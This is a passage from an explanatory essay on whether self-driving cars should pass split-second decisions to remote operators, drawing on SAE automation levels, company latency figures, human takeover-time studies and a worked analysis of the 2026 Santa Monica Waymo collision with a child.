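# Whether a self-driving car should be allowed to hand a split-second decision to a remote human operator

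## What it means for a car to hand a decision to a remote person

A self-driving car can travel with nobody at the wheel, usually inside a mapped area and in conditions its maker has planned for. Its hardware and software, together called an *automated driving system*, steer, brake and monitor the road without a human driver. The American company Waymo ran about 3,000 such cars as taxis in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), and they gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

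Robotaxis and self-driving trucks typically have remote staff who help them through complicated scenes, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo keeps about 70 such people on duty at any moment, roughly one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) places their centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A *remote operator* is anyone who influences a car from a distance, whether by advising it or by driving it. In a *handover*, the car passes a decision, or control itself, to a person.

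The usual examples of a handover are undramatic, such as a blocked lane or a bag in the road. The dispute is about *split-second decisions*, choices whose outcome is settled within a second or two of the danger becoming visible, as when a child runs into the street. The question is whether the rules should let a car pass such a decision to a remote operator or require it to act alone.

According to the speed argument, the car's computer can detect a hazard and brake before a remote operator has received the picture, understood it and sent an answer. Waiting for the operator would use up the only time left to prevent the crash.

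According to the accountability argument, a person should make any choice that may kill someone, because a person can explain the choice and be blamed or punished if it was wrong. Software cannot be blamed or punished, so it should not make the final decision about who gets hurt, however quickly it works.

### What the car must manage by itself

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016 and published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is deciding where and when to go. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding whether to overtake. Operational effort covers split-second reactions, such as making small steering corrections or braking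 for a sudden obstacle. An automated driving system does all of the tactical and operational work while it is on.

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. Up to Level 2 a person is driving, even if the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, because the person has to watch the road and step in without warning. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving. At Levels 3 and 4 it works only under the conditions its maker designed it for, such as on certain motorways or in one city centre. At Level 5 it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

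Level 3 and Level 4 cars differ in what they do when the system can't continue driving, either because a part has failed or because the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 car asks a person, who must be ready, to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. That person normally sits in the driver's seat, though the 2021 edition also allows for driverless Level 3 cars with the person in a remote centre. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a safe state that is usually a stop, by itself. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

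A car that can usually, but not always, pull over by itself does not count as Level 4. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, gave an example in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A car that pulls over by itself whenever it finds a shoulder, but might fail on a bridge that has none, is still Level 3.

SAE counts responses to time-critical events as part of the system's normal operation at Level 3 as well as Level 4, so a Level 3 car generally isn't meant to call for a human in an emergency. Wendling said bluntly of passing such moments to the waiting person, "That doesn't make sense," and added that German law already reflected this. The exception is an evident mechanical failure. If a tyre bursts, SAE expects the Level 3 person to feel the car pull to one side and take over without any request. A remote person wouldn't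 feel the pull, so they could do this job only if the equipment conveyed the failure in some other way.

The safe state at Level 4 is only relatively safe. SAE asks for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and a halt in the car's own lane can qualify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous. The maker assigns the level based on what it designed the car to do, and SAE writes that no complete set of tests could verify the level. "Level 4" on a company's website therefore describes what the car is meant to manage alone, which is weaker than evidence that it does.

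### From answering a question to taking the wheel

A remote operator can either assist the car or drive it. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance sends the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. In *remote driving*, a person at a distance directly controls the steering, braking and acceleration. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) collects the designs that engineers have proposed for both, which can be roughly ordered by how much the operator does.

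In the most limited form of remote help, the operator answers a question and the car still does all the planning and driving. For example, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A remote operator looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car it can go ahead. In one design from the survey, the operator outlines the object on a screen, and the software then treats that patch of road as free.

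At the next level up, the person approves a manoeuvre the car proposes. Say a van has double-parked and the only way past it crosses a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The software computes a few possible paths and displays them over the camera picture. The operator picks one, and the software adjusts it to avoid obstacles and follows it.

The operator can also draw the path. If roadworks have appeared overnight and the car has found no way through, the operator clicks a line of points on a map or a camera image for it to follow. This can be either assistance or remote driving, and the two might look much the same to the operator. Majstorović and colleagues class it as assistance when the car treats the points as a suggestion and plans its own movement around whatever its sensors detect. They class it as remote driving when the operator also sets the speed and the car follows the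 prescribed line without replanning.

At the top, the person drives, typically with a steering wheel, pedals and a bank of screens. SAE's example is a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that has broken down and parked itself, and that a remote driver then takes back to the depot. (There is also a hybrid, shared control, in which the person steers but the car can override a command that would cause a collision.)

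Most American companies say that their remote staff generally provide guidance, approvals or clarifications and don't touch the controls. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises replies from seven companies that Senator Markey wrote to in February 2026. Tesla was an exception because its staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says its agents never drive, although The Star reports that its Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes, could move a stopped vehicle. All seven companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff doubt this, because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

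Wendling gave the example of a car going around the double-parked vehicle. She said the car is Level 3 if a remote person steers it with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car does the steering. This seems slightly inconsistent with SAE's classification of the campus delivery vehicle as Level 4, even though a remote driver takes it home. The difference seems to be that the delivery vehicle's system had already finished its job by parking, whereas the car in the street needs a human driver to continue an ordinary trip.

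Beyond this, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the industry and the standards bodies apply the terms inconsistently. One disagreement that bears directly on split-second decisions is how to classify someone who watches a car's camera feed with a finger over an emergency-stop button. Majstorović and colleagues would call this remote *monitoring*, and they leave it out of their survey because the person can influence so little. The British Standards Institution calls it remote *driving*, a term that in BSI (2023) includes anyone who monitors the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", whether or not they ever steer. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes immediate safety-critical interventions.

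I think BSI has the better of this — no: the point is what the person is there to do.

Someone whose job is to watch for emergencies and respond to them is doing part of the driving task, even when no emergency occurs. On that reading, anyone who receives a split-second decision from a car is a remote driver, even if they are called an assistant. The European Union draws a similar line. Its Regulation 2022/1426, as quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, provides that a "remote intervention operator" shall not drive and that the system keeps performing the driving task.

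### How long the decision can wait

The rungs of the ladder describe how much the remote person does. The dispute between speed and accountability depends more on how quickly the car must send the decision to that person and receive an answer.

If a child runs out between parked cars, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second, will have braked or reached the child within a second or two. A request to a remote operator and the reply would both have to fit inside that time. Some of it would go to *latency*, the delay before a signal sent by the car or the operator reaches the other, which the companies that gave Markey averages put at roughly a tenth to a third of a second each way. The operator would also need time to build *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is around the car and what is about to happen. Waymo's agents respond to requests and don't watch the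 cars continuously, so the agent who took this request would be seeing the street for the first time.

Just after a crash, when the car has stopped or is stopping, there are several seconds to decide whether it should stay where it is or clear the lane, and to check whether anybody is lying close to the wheels. A remote operator might well help with this. But the car will be doing something while the operator looks, even if it is only standing still, so the software's default behaviour partly determines the response before the operator gives any instruction.

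When a car has stopped at a blocked lane, the decision has no fixed deadline. A slow answer delays the passengers and the traffic behind. Remote assistance fits this case best. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) explains that a reasonable delay does no harm if cars ask for help from a safe place, ideally while stopped. A car stopped on a railway crossing, however, needs an answer before a train comes.

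The companies and their critics disagree about which of these situations remote staff deal with. Senator Edward J. Markey's office describes cars that suddenly find themselves in danger and need guidance when every millisecond counts. The companies say their systems can perform all driving tasks safely without remote help, and several say that a car that loses contact with its operator will typically pull over. If they are right, remote staff have no part in split-second decisions. Outsiders can't easily check, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

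### In time, well, and answerable

Arguments about remote operators tend to confuse three questions. The first is who can decide in time, which can be answered by measuring sensors, networks and human reactions. The second is who decides well, which depends on judgement, and extra time doesn't guarantee good judgement. A person can recognise an empty bag that has stopped the software, but even with time to look, a person can still give a car the wrong answer about a school bus. The third is who is responsible for the result, which is a legal and moral question.

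People who argue from speed are concerned with timing, while those who argue from accountability are concerned with who answers for the decision, which is partly why the two sides so often fail to address each other's points. Neither argument establishes whether the car or the remote operator would make the better choice.

The party responsible for a decision also does not have to be the one who made it. Goodall describes model legislation from the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts laws for American states to adopt, under which every automated vehicle must have a registered provider that is responsible for its traffic violations. The provider can be a company, and it needs no driving licence. Under such a rule, someone is responsible for an emergency stop even if no human ordered it. A different rule could blame a remote operator for whatever the car hits, even if the operator had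 only half a second to look at a screen.

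## How long a remote person takes to respond: what the measurements show

Several things have to happen between the moment a hazard appears and the moment a car obeys a remote operator. The car's request waits until an operator is free. The operator notices the alert, receives the video, understands the scene and chooses a response. The command travels back, and the brakes or the steering act on it. The car keeps moving in the meantime:

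*distance travelled = speed × total response time*

*total response time = waiting + noticing + video delay + understanding + choosing + command delay + actuation*

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in each tenth of a second. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed until the operator responds. A car that starts braking before then covers less ground, but it has already made the most urgent part of the decision alone. Adding the delays together may also slightly overstate the total, since video can arrive while the operator is still noticing the alert.

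### The delay on the line

Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti (2021), in *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, divide the transmission delay into "glass latency", the time from the car's camera to the operator's monitor, and "actuator latency", the time from the operator's controls to the car's actuators. Both include delays in the hardware and the mobile network. The operator therefore reacts to an old picture, and the resulting command is delayed again on its way to the car.

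The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. Aurora and Tesla gave neither. The other companies' typical figures are one-way, but a handover needs a signal in each direction, so the last column below adds the latencies for both directions. Where a company gave only one figure, the column doubles it, assuming that both directions are equally slow.

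| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Round trip (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | none published | 300 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none published | 400 ms |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | none published | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | none published | 380 ms |
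| Zoox | none published | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora | gave none | gave none | – |
| Tesla | gave none | gave none | – |

The figures are hard to compare. Waymo gives medians, so half of its transmissions are slower than the number in the table, by an amount the median doesn't show. Waymo also describes its figure as the speed of the connection, which may leave out some of the delay from cameras and monitors. The senator's staff don't say whether the worst cases are one-way.

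According to Markey's office, neither research nor any federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. Each company sets its own threshold.

### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

The senator's report cites one number, 300 milliseconds, as enough to make remote driving dangerous. It comes from a simulator experiment published in 2019. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes the experiment in full.

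Twenty-eight licensed drivers each sat in a car-like seat with a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. They drove a slalom around pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two vehicles. They did each task with an added delay of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in each direction. The equipment itself added 67 milliseconds in total, so drivers waited 67, 367 or 667 milliseconds to see the effect of turning the wheel. They also drove a longer route on which the delay varied.

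In the slalom, the median driver's average speed fell from 20 kilometres per hour with no delay to 15 with the longest delay. Drivers also steered more sharply, wandered more within the lane and left it more often. On the winding road, the shorter delay made drivers brake harder but had little effect on how well they kept their lane. The longer delay made them slower and less steady. Neumeier found no significant difference in parking. Drivers' workload ratings rose from 4.5 to 7.5 and then to 13 as the delay increased.

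He concluded from this that a *round trip* below 300 milliseconds is short enough for skilled and trained operators, although even the shorter delay might be too long in the slalom. He called the results first tendencies.

Markey's office compares Neumeier's round-trip limit of 300 milliseconds with the companies' one-way figures, which makes the companies look better than they should. Waymo's one-way figure of 150 milliseconds for its American staff is 300 milliseconds round trip, so it is at the limit rather than half of it. The round-trip figure for staff abroad is well above the limit.

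The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because Neumeier tested people who steered continuously, while Waymo's agents answer questions as the car drives itself. A delay that makes it hard to steer through a slalom may not matter to someone confirming that an object is an empty bag. Neumeier's experiment measured how well people control a car when what they see is slightly delayed. It didn't measure how long a remote person needs to react to an emergency, because the drivers were following a course and no child ran out in front of them.

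Other measurements of that kind of control fall in a similar range. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a test with a small mobile robot. Operators first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. They didn't slow down significantly further between 400 and 500 milliseconds, which suggests that they had run out of ways to compensate.

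The vehicle's machinery can affect response time as much as the radio link does. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) covers about 250 seconds of driving over a mobile network. The network and the steering system together could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, and the steering system strongly influenced how the vehicle responded. The researchers considered their system safe below 20 kilometres per hour. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour, or about 16 kilometres per hour.

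The harm done by a varying delay is less clear. According to *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), earlier work shows that remote driving tolerates a small, stable delay better than a highly variable one. Neumeier could not confirm this, but he tested the varying delay on a different road from the constant delays and warned that the road might explain his result.

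### How long a person takes to act

The network can deliver a picture in a quarter of a second, but the operator then has to respond to it. The largest body of timing data for that step comes from drivers in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking back control, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times. Timing began when the car signalled the driver to take over or, if it gave no signal, when the critical event began. It ended when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Each time therefore combines noticing, understanding, choosing, and moving the hands and feet to the controls.

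The average response time was 2.72 seconds. In urgent conditions it was 2.25 seconds, with "urgent" meaning that a collision was at most eight seconds away or that participants were told to react as fast as they could.

Average response times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but neither extreme is much help in estimating response times in road emergencies. One of the fastest groups, at 0.87 seconds, only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

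People take longer to respond when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. So 2.25 seconds is not a lower limit on human reaction time, and a defender of remote operators could fairly reply that someone with less time would respond faster.

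A quick response can still be a bad one. In another review that Zhang and colleagues describe, Radlmayr and Bengler concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. In a third, Walch and others concluded that ten seconds is adequate. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 94 metres in seven seconds and 134 metres in ten.

Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credit Zhang's analysis with showing that more time also leads to better takeovers, but this seems to be a mix-up. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the analysis, state in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it looked at the time taken, not the quality of the takeover. The quality finding comes from Radlmayr and Bengler's review of eleven studies. Martens and Zhang also warn that averages hide individuals who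 took much longer, and that those outliers are the people who crash.

Some of the findings suggest that a remote operator could respond faster than these drivers. Drivers responded one second faster the second time they had to take over, and remote operators get plenty of practice. Drivers holding a phone or tablet were 1.33 seconds slower, and an employer can keep those devices out of a control room. People responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert they could hear or feel than to a purely visual one, though only a few studies tested this.

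In one comparison, however, drivers whose job included watching the road took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond, against 2.80 seconds for drivers whose cars allowed them to look away. Waymo's agents resemble the second group, since they don't watch a car before it requests help.

### Arriving in the middle of the scene

A driver who looks up from a phone is already at the scene. She can feel how fast the car is going, hear a horn and turn her head to look around. A remote operator lacks these advantages and may have been looking at a street in a different city a minute earlier.

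Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, note that operators usually join a session without context and may not know what led the car into its situation. They add that an operator working over a video link can't feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings, and has difficulty judging speed, depth and the slope of the road. Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, also lists a narrow field of view and the work of choosing between cameras.

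The procedure also takes time. In the sequence that experts worked out for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator receives a notification, checks it, confirms it and connects to the car before assessing the scene. A person in the driver's seat starts with the assessment, which is one reason to treat in-car times as optimistic for a remote operator who waits for calls.

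Designers have tried to help operators assess the situation faster. Tener and Lanir put a status bar at the top of the operator's screen, showing the speed limit, notices from earlier stretches of road and warnings about what lies ahead. Graf developed software that helps the operator see what triggered the request, and a camera control that follows the operator's head and gaze. Both ideas supply some of the missing situation awareness, but a status bar also takes time to read. Tener and Lanir tried theirs on 14 experienced operators with a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic and a stationary obstacle, none of which has to be resolved within two seconds.

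Once operators have a view of the scene, they can judge it very quickly. Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021) gives the example of a novelty trailer shaped like a dog. The software may classify it as an animal, then detect it travelling at speed along a motorway, which doesn't fit that classification. A person would probably recognise it as a trailer at a glance if the picture was clear enough.

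The video a remote operator sees may often not be good enough to drive by. In an online survey, Neumeier asked people to rate compressed video from ten real drives and say whether they would trust themselves to drive a car with it. He kept 70 sets of answers. At least one quality level was good enough for eight of the drives, but none was for the other two, a rainy night in a suburb and a rainy highway at dawn or dusk. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) has since examined delay and damaged video together, as an operator on a weak connection would meet them.

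Nearly all the timing evidence comes from simulators; only five of Zhang's 129 studies used a real car. For reaction times alone, this may matter less than it seems, since the quality of the simulator made no significant difference to the average. A desk simulator arguably resembles remote operation more than it does ordinary driving, because a remote operator also looks at monitors and feels no motion.

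Simulator tests don't reproduce all the conditions of the job. A participant knows that something will happen within the hour. An operator may sit through a quiet shift and then get one urgent call, over a failing connection, with a real person in the road. Test protocols can also filter out the worst outcomes. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes an experiment with nine participants, who first practised with the delay. A run was valid only if the vehicle didn't roll over, didn't stay off the road for five seconds and averaged at least 18 kilometres per hour, so averages from such runs cover only drives that went reasonably well.

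Evidence from real streets is scarcer. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car stepped in because of the remote driver's performance. That count alone does not give an error rate. The paper lists latency and the lack of physical feedback among the problems that affect what remote drivers perceive and how they control the car.

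### When many cars ask at once

This section has so far assumed that an operator is free to take the call. In the control centres that Tener and Lanir describe, a request may have to wait. Software assesses its urgency and other characteristics, places it in a queue and matches it with the next suitable operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide cars past road works, calls this wait "neglected time" and treats it as the most important measure of efficiency when requests arrive in parallel. None of the latency figures that companies gave Senator Markey includes it.

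Waymo has about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, including its Event Response Team, which also has to coordinate with the emergency services. The ratio is workable because most cars don't need help at any given moment. At an assumed 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could resolve 140 requests a minute, or almost three per car per hour.

This works only while the cars get into difficulty independently of each other, but in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many cars requested help at once. A blackout can turn off traffic lights across whole districts, and every car that reaches a dark junction may need the same help. If 600 of the 3,000 cars sent requests together, the last would wait about four and a half minutes for an answer, again assuming 30 seconds per request. Sorting the queue by urgency doesn't help much when hundreds of requests are equally urgent. Cars that stop to wait may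 also block the junction for other cars, which then need help too.

A car with a child in front of it can't sit still until a remote operator answers, as a car at a dark junction can. A rule that sent split-second decisions to remote operators would therefore need enough idle operators at all times to cover the busiest minute of the year.

### Adding up the parts

The table lists the measured times and how far a car travels in each at 30 miles per hour. Takeover studies usually time noticing, understanding and choosing together, so these three steps share a row.

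| Part of the response | Measured time | Distance at 30 mph | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an operator | zero if one is free, otherwise open-ended | from zero upwards | no measurement |
| Video delay | 0.10–0.30 s | 1.3–4 m | typical figures from companies |
| Noticing, understanding, choosing | 0.69–19.79 s; 2.25 s on average when urgent | 9–265 m; 30 m when urgent | drivers in the car, Zhang and colleagues |
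| Command delay | 0.08–0.25 s | 1–3.4 m | typical figures from companies |
| Actuation | up to 0.75 s, including the command delay | up to 10 m | steering, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* |

If an operator in the United States is available immediately, works over Waymo's median connection and responds as fast as the average driver in a study of urgent situations, the total delay is 2.55 seconds, excluding the time the brakes take to act. In that time, the car travels 34 metres without slowing down.

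The connection accounts for only 4 of those 34 metres. Moving the operator from the Philippines to Arizona would save about 2.7 metres, and a network with no delay would still leave 30. Senator Markey's concern about latency is reasonable for a car that someone steers remotely, but in a sudden hazard, the time a person needs to understand the situation matters far more than the network delay.

More favourable assumptions bring the total down. If the operator responds in 1.14 seconds, as drivers did when they had only three seconds, the same connection gives a total of 1.44 seconds, or 19 metres of travel. The fastest average in Zhang's data, combined with the fastest connection in the companies' replies, gives 0.89 seconds and 12 metres. To get near that, an operator would have to be watching the right car already, expecting trouble, with a single button to press. That is possible in principle,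 but it would take roughly one operator for every moving car, rather than one for every 43.

At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 11 metres in 2.55 seconds, so a remote person has some chance of stopping it for an obstacle that was visible from further away.

### Whether better tools remove the delay

Engineers have two main remedies for latency. One is shared control, in which the car overrides dangerous commands. The other is a *predictive display*, which overlays the car's probable current position on the delayed video.

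Saparia and colleagues combined a predictive display with a controller that can adjust the operator's steering and speed. The controller repeatedly looks a short way ahead and searches for the steering and acceleration that best satisfy several aims at once. It applies separate penalties for departing from the operator's steering angle, departing from the operator's chosen speed, and getting closer to an obstacle. A limit on how far it can depart from the operator's steering is meant to keep the car from baffling the operator. Because the controller already predicts the car's movement, the display can use that prediction to show where the car will be after one signal round trip. Older displays assumed that the car would hold its speed and steering angle until then.

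The test of this method used a vehicle simulator, with a mathematical model in place of the human operator. It can therefore show that the method works as control engineering, but not that people understand a scene any sooner. Graf's version, the Predictive Corridor, also marks the area in which the car will keep travelling if the connection fails, which is useful to know before giving a command.

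Both displays correct for the movement of the car itself, which is fairly predictable over half a second, but they don't make the signal travel faster. A child who stepped off the kerb after the camera took the latest picture on the screen still won't appear in it.

Another remedy for latency is to have the operator draw a path for the car to follow instead of steering it directly. In a simulation reported in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), this method coped better with latency than direct steering did but took longer to finish the task. The extra time makes it suitable for a car stuck behind roadworks but not for one about to hit something.

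Brecht and colleagues cite two comparisons in which shared control reduced collisions relative to direct steering. It could also help in a split second, because software in the car avoids the obstacle without waiting for the remote operator. Saparia's controller did its calculations in under 50 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor. However, this design leaves the emergency decision to the car rather than the operator.

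## Santa Monica, 2026: a car brakes for a child with no time to ask

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The main public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

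The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 miles per hour. In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, and went towards its front. She then quickly crossed the street between that vehicle and the one ahead, a tall Chevrolet Suburban SUV. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

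After the impact, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The NTSB mentions no earlier contact between the car and remote staff.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. The NTSB gives the same starting speed but no impact speed, so for now Waymo's account is the only source for the lower figure.

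The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Neither agency seems to have published findings by early November 2026, and the NTSB has not named a probable cause. NHTSA's newest step on Waymo concerns a different problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a recall query into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses.

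### Three metres of braking

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has said how hard the car braked. Suppose it lost 8 metres per second of speed every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Seventeen miles per hour is 7.6 metres per second, and 6 miles per hour is 2.7, so:

*braking time = (7.6 − 2.7) / 8 ≈ 0.6 seconds*

*braking distance = (7.6² − 2.7²) / (2 × 8) ≈ 3.2 metres*

The car therefore started to brake about 3.2 metres from the girl. At a steady 17 miles per hour, it would have covered that distance in 0.42 seconds. A remote operator could have softened the impact only if a command had reached the brakes within that time.

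Signal delay alone would have used up most of the available time. At Waymo's median latency for staff in the United States, 150 milliseconds each way, the car travels 2.3 metres while the picture goes out and the command comes back. At the 250 milliseconds Waymo gives for staff abroad, it travels 3.8 metres, so it would have hit the girl before the command arrived. Both distances assume the operator responds instantly, but even the fastest group in Zhang's takeover data needed 0.69 seconds.

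The calculation ignores the moment real brakes take to build up force, and "under 6" could mean 5. It also counts time only from when the car began to brake. If the system needed a few tenths of a second to react after the girl appeared, an operator who received the picture straight away would have had that time too. Gentler braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would stretch the distance to 4.2 metres. A command from abroad could then have slowed the car over the last 40 centimetres, but the operator would again have had no time to think.

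The arithmetic also leaves out the girl's movement. She came from the car's left and its right-hand side hit her, so she had nearly cleared its path. A car that braked later would have reached her path sooner and hit her nearer the middle of the bonnet, or conceivably passed in front of her.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's simulation

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. The company presents the difference between 14 and 6 as a safety benefit of its system. That is a large difference for the person hit, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car carries more than five times as much energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6.

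It takes only a small difference in timing to produce it. At the assumed braking rate, slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2 metres, so the simulated human must have started braking 2 metres later than the car, or about a quarter of a second. That makes Waymo's claim fairly plausible on its face. It also shows how little a remote operator could have contributed:

| Who brakes | Braking starts after the car's own | Braking distance left | Impact speed |
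|---|---|---|---|
| The car (Waymo's figure) | – | 3.2 m | 6 mph |
| Attentive human at the wheel (Waymo's figure) | 0.26 s | 1.2 m | 14 mph |
| Remote operator in the US who needs no time to react | 0.30 s | 0.9 m | 15 mph |
| Remote operator abroad who needs no time to react | 0.50 s | none | 17 mph |
| Remote operator in the US who reacts in 1.14 s | 1.44 s | none | 17 mph |

Only the two impact speeds marked as Waymo's come from the company. The other figures are calculated from those speeds, the median latencies and the assumed braking rate. The 1.14 seconds is the shorter takeover time from Eriksson and Stanton's review.

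The human driver in the second row is a software model. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company used its older model of human driving for the claim. That model is apparently NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which means someone sober and alert who is already looking at the danger when it develops. Waymo's own researchers built it, and the company uses it to decide whether new software is ready for the road.

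NIEON specifies when the driver responds and what the driver does. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the timing part, which is based on surprise, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. A driver expects the scene to continue normally, for instance with nobody stepping out of a queue of cars. Once enough evidence against that expectation builds up, the driver brakes or swerves. A sudden, unmistakable danger therefore produces a faster response than one that develops gradually.

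In the practical version of this method, an analyst reviews a recording and marks by hand when the first surprising evidence appeared. If Waymo's analysts did this for the Santa Monica scene, their result depends heavily on where they put the mark. They could have chosen the moment the top of the girl's head showed beside the SUV, or the moment she stepped into the lane. Moving the mark a quarter of a second earlier would make the simulated human brake at the same moment as the car and hit the girl at the same 6 miles per hour.

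The NIEON model simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, note that this overstates human performance, since a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing how it will end. They add that no real population drives as well as NIEON, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In these respects, Waymo has chosen a demanding benchmark for its car.

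Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them again, replacing a human driver with either its own system or NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. According to The Robot Report, Waymo's system prevented 75 per cent of the crashes and NIEON 62 per cent. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, and NIEON by 84 per cent.

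### How far outsiders have checked the model

Peer review is the main outside check on NIEON. The response-time paper appeared in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, and all four of its authors worked at Waymo. Reviewers would have judged whether the method was sound, but not its application to the Santa Monica crash, which happened nearly two years after publication. Waymo's post about the crash gives the simulation's result but not the response time it assumed or the point at which the simulated driver first noticed the girl, so outsiders can't repeat the simulation from the post. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgement.

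NHTSA told Waymo to describe every simulation and analysis relating to the crash, including the measures and criteria used. It also asked when the car had requested remote help, where the helper was and how much latency there was. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but no answers.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON deals mainly with when a person reacts, while ReD simulates the whole encounter, including how a competent driver anticipates and avoids risks. ReD also needs no hand annotation, which would remove the concern about where an analyst puts the mark. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside academics can test it.

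The published tests of ReD don't yet cover a case like Santa Monica. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car cuts across the lane, and a car at a junction fails to give way. The researchers tuned the model by hand to match people in the first two, then ran it unchanged on the third. That is a fair test of whether the model carries over to a new kind of conflict, but none of the situations involved a pedestrian, such as a child coming out from behind an SUV. Waymo's announcement of ReD doesn't include a rerun of the Santa Monica crash either.

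### The speed argument, premise by premise

Santa Monica is about as good a case as the speed argument could hope for. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a split-second decision, the harm depends heavily on how soon the car starts to brake or steer.
2. The car's own system can start in time to reduce the harm.
3. A remote operator's answer comes too late to do the same.
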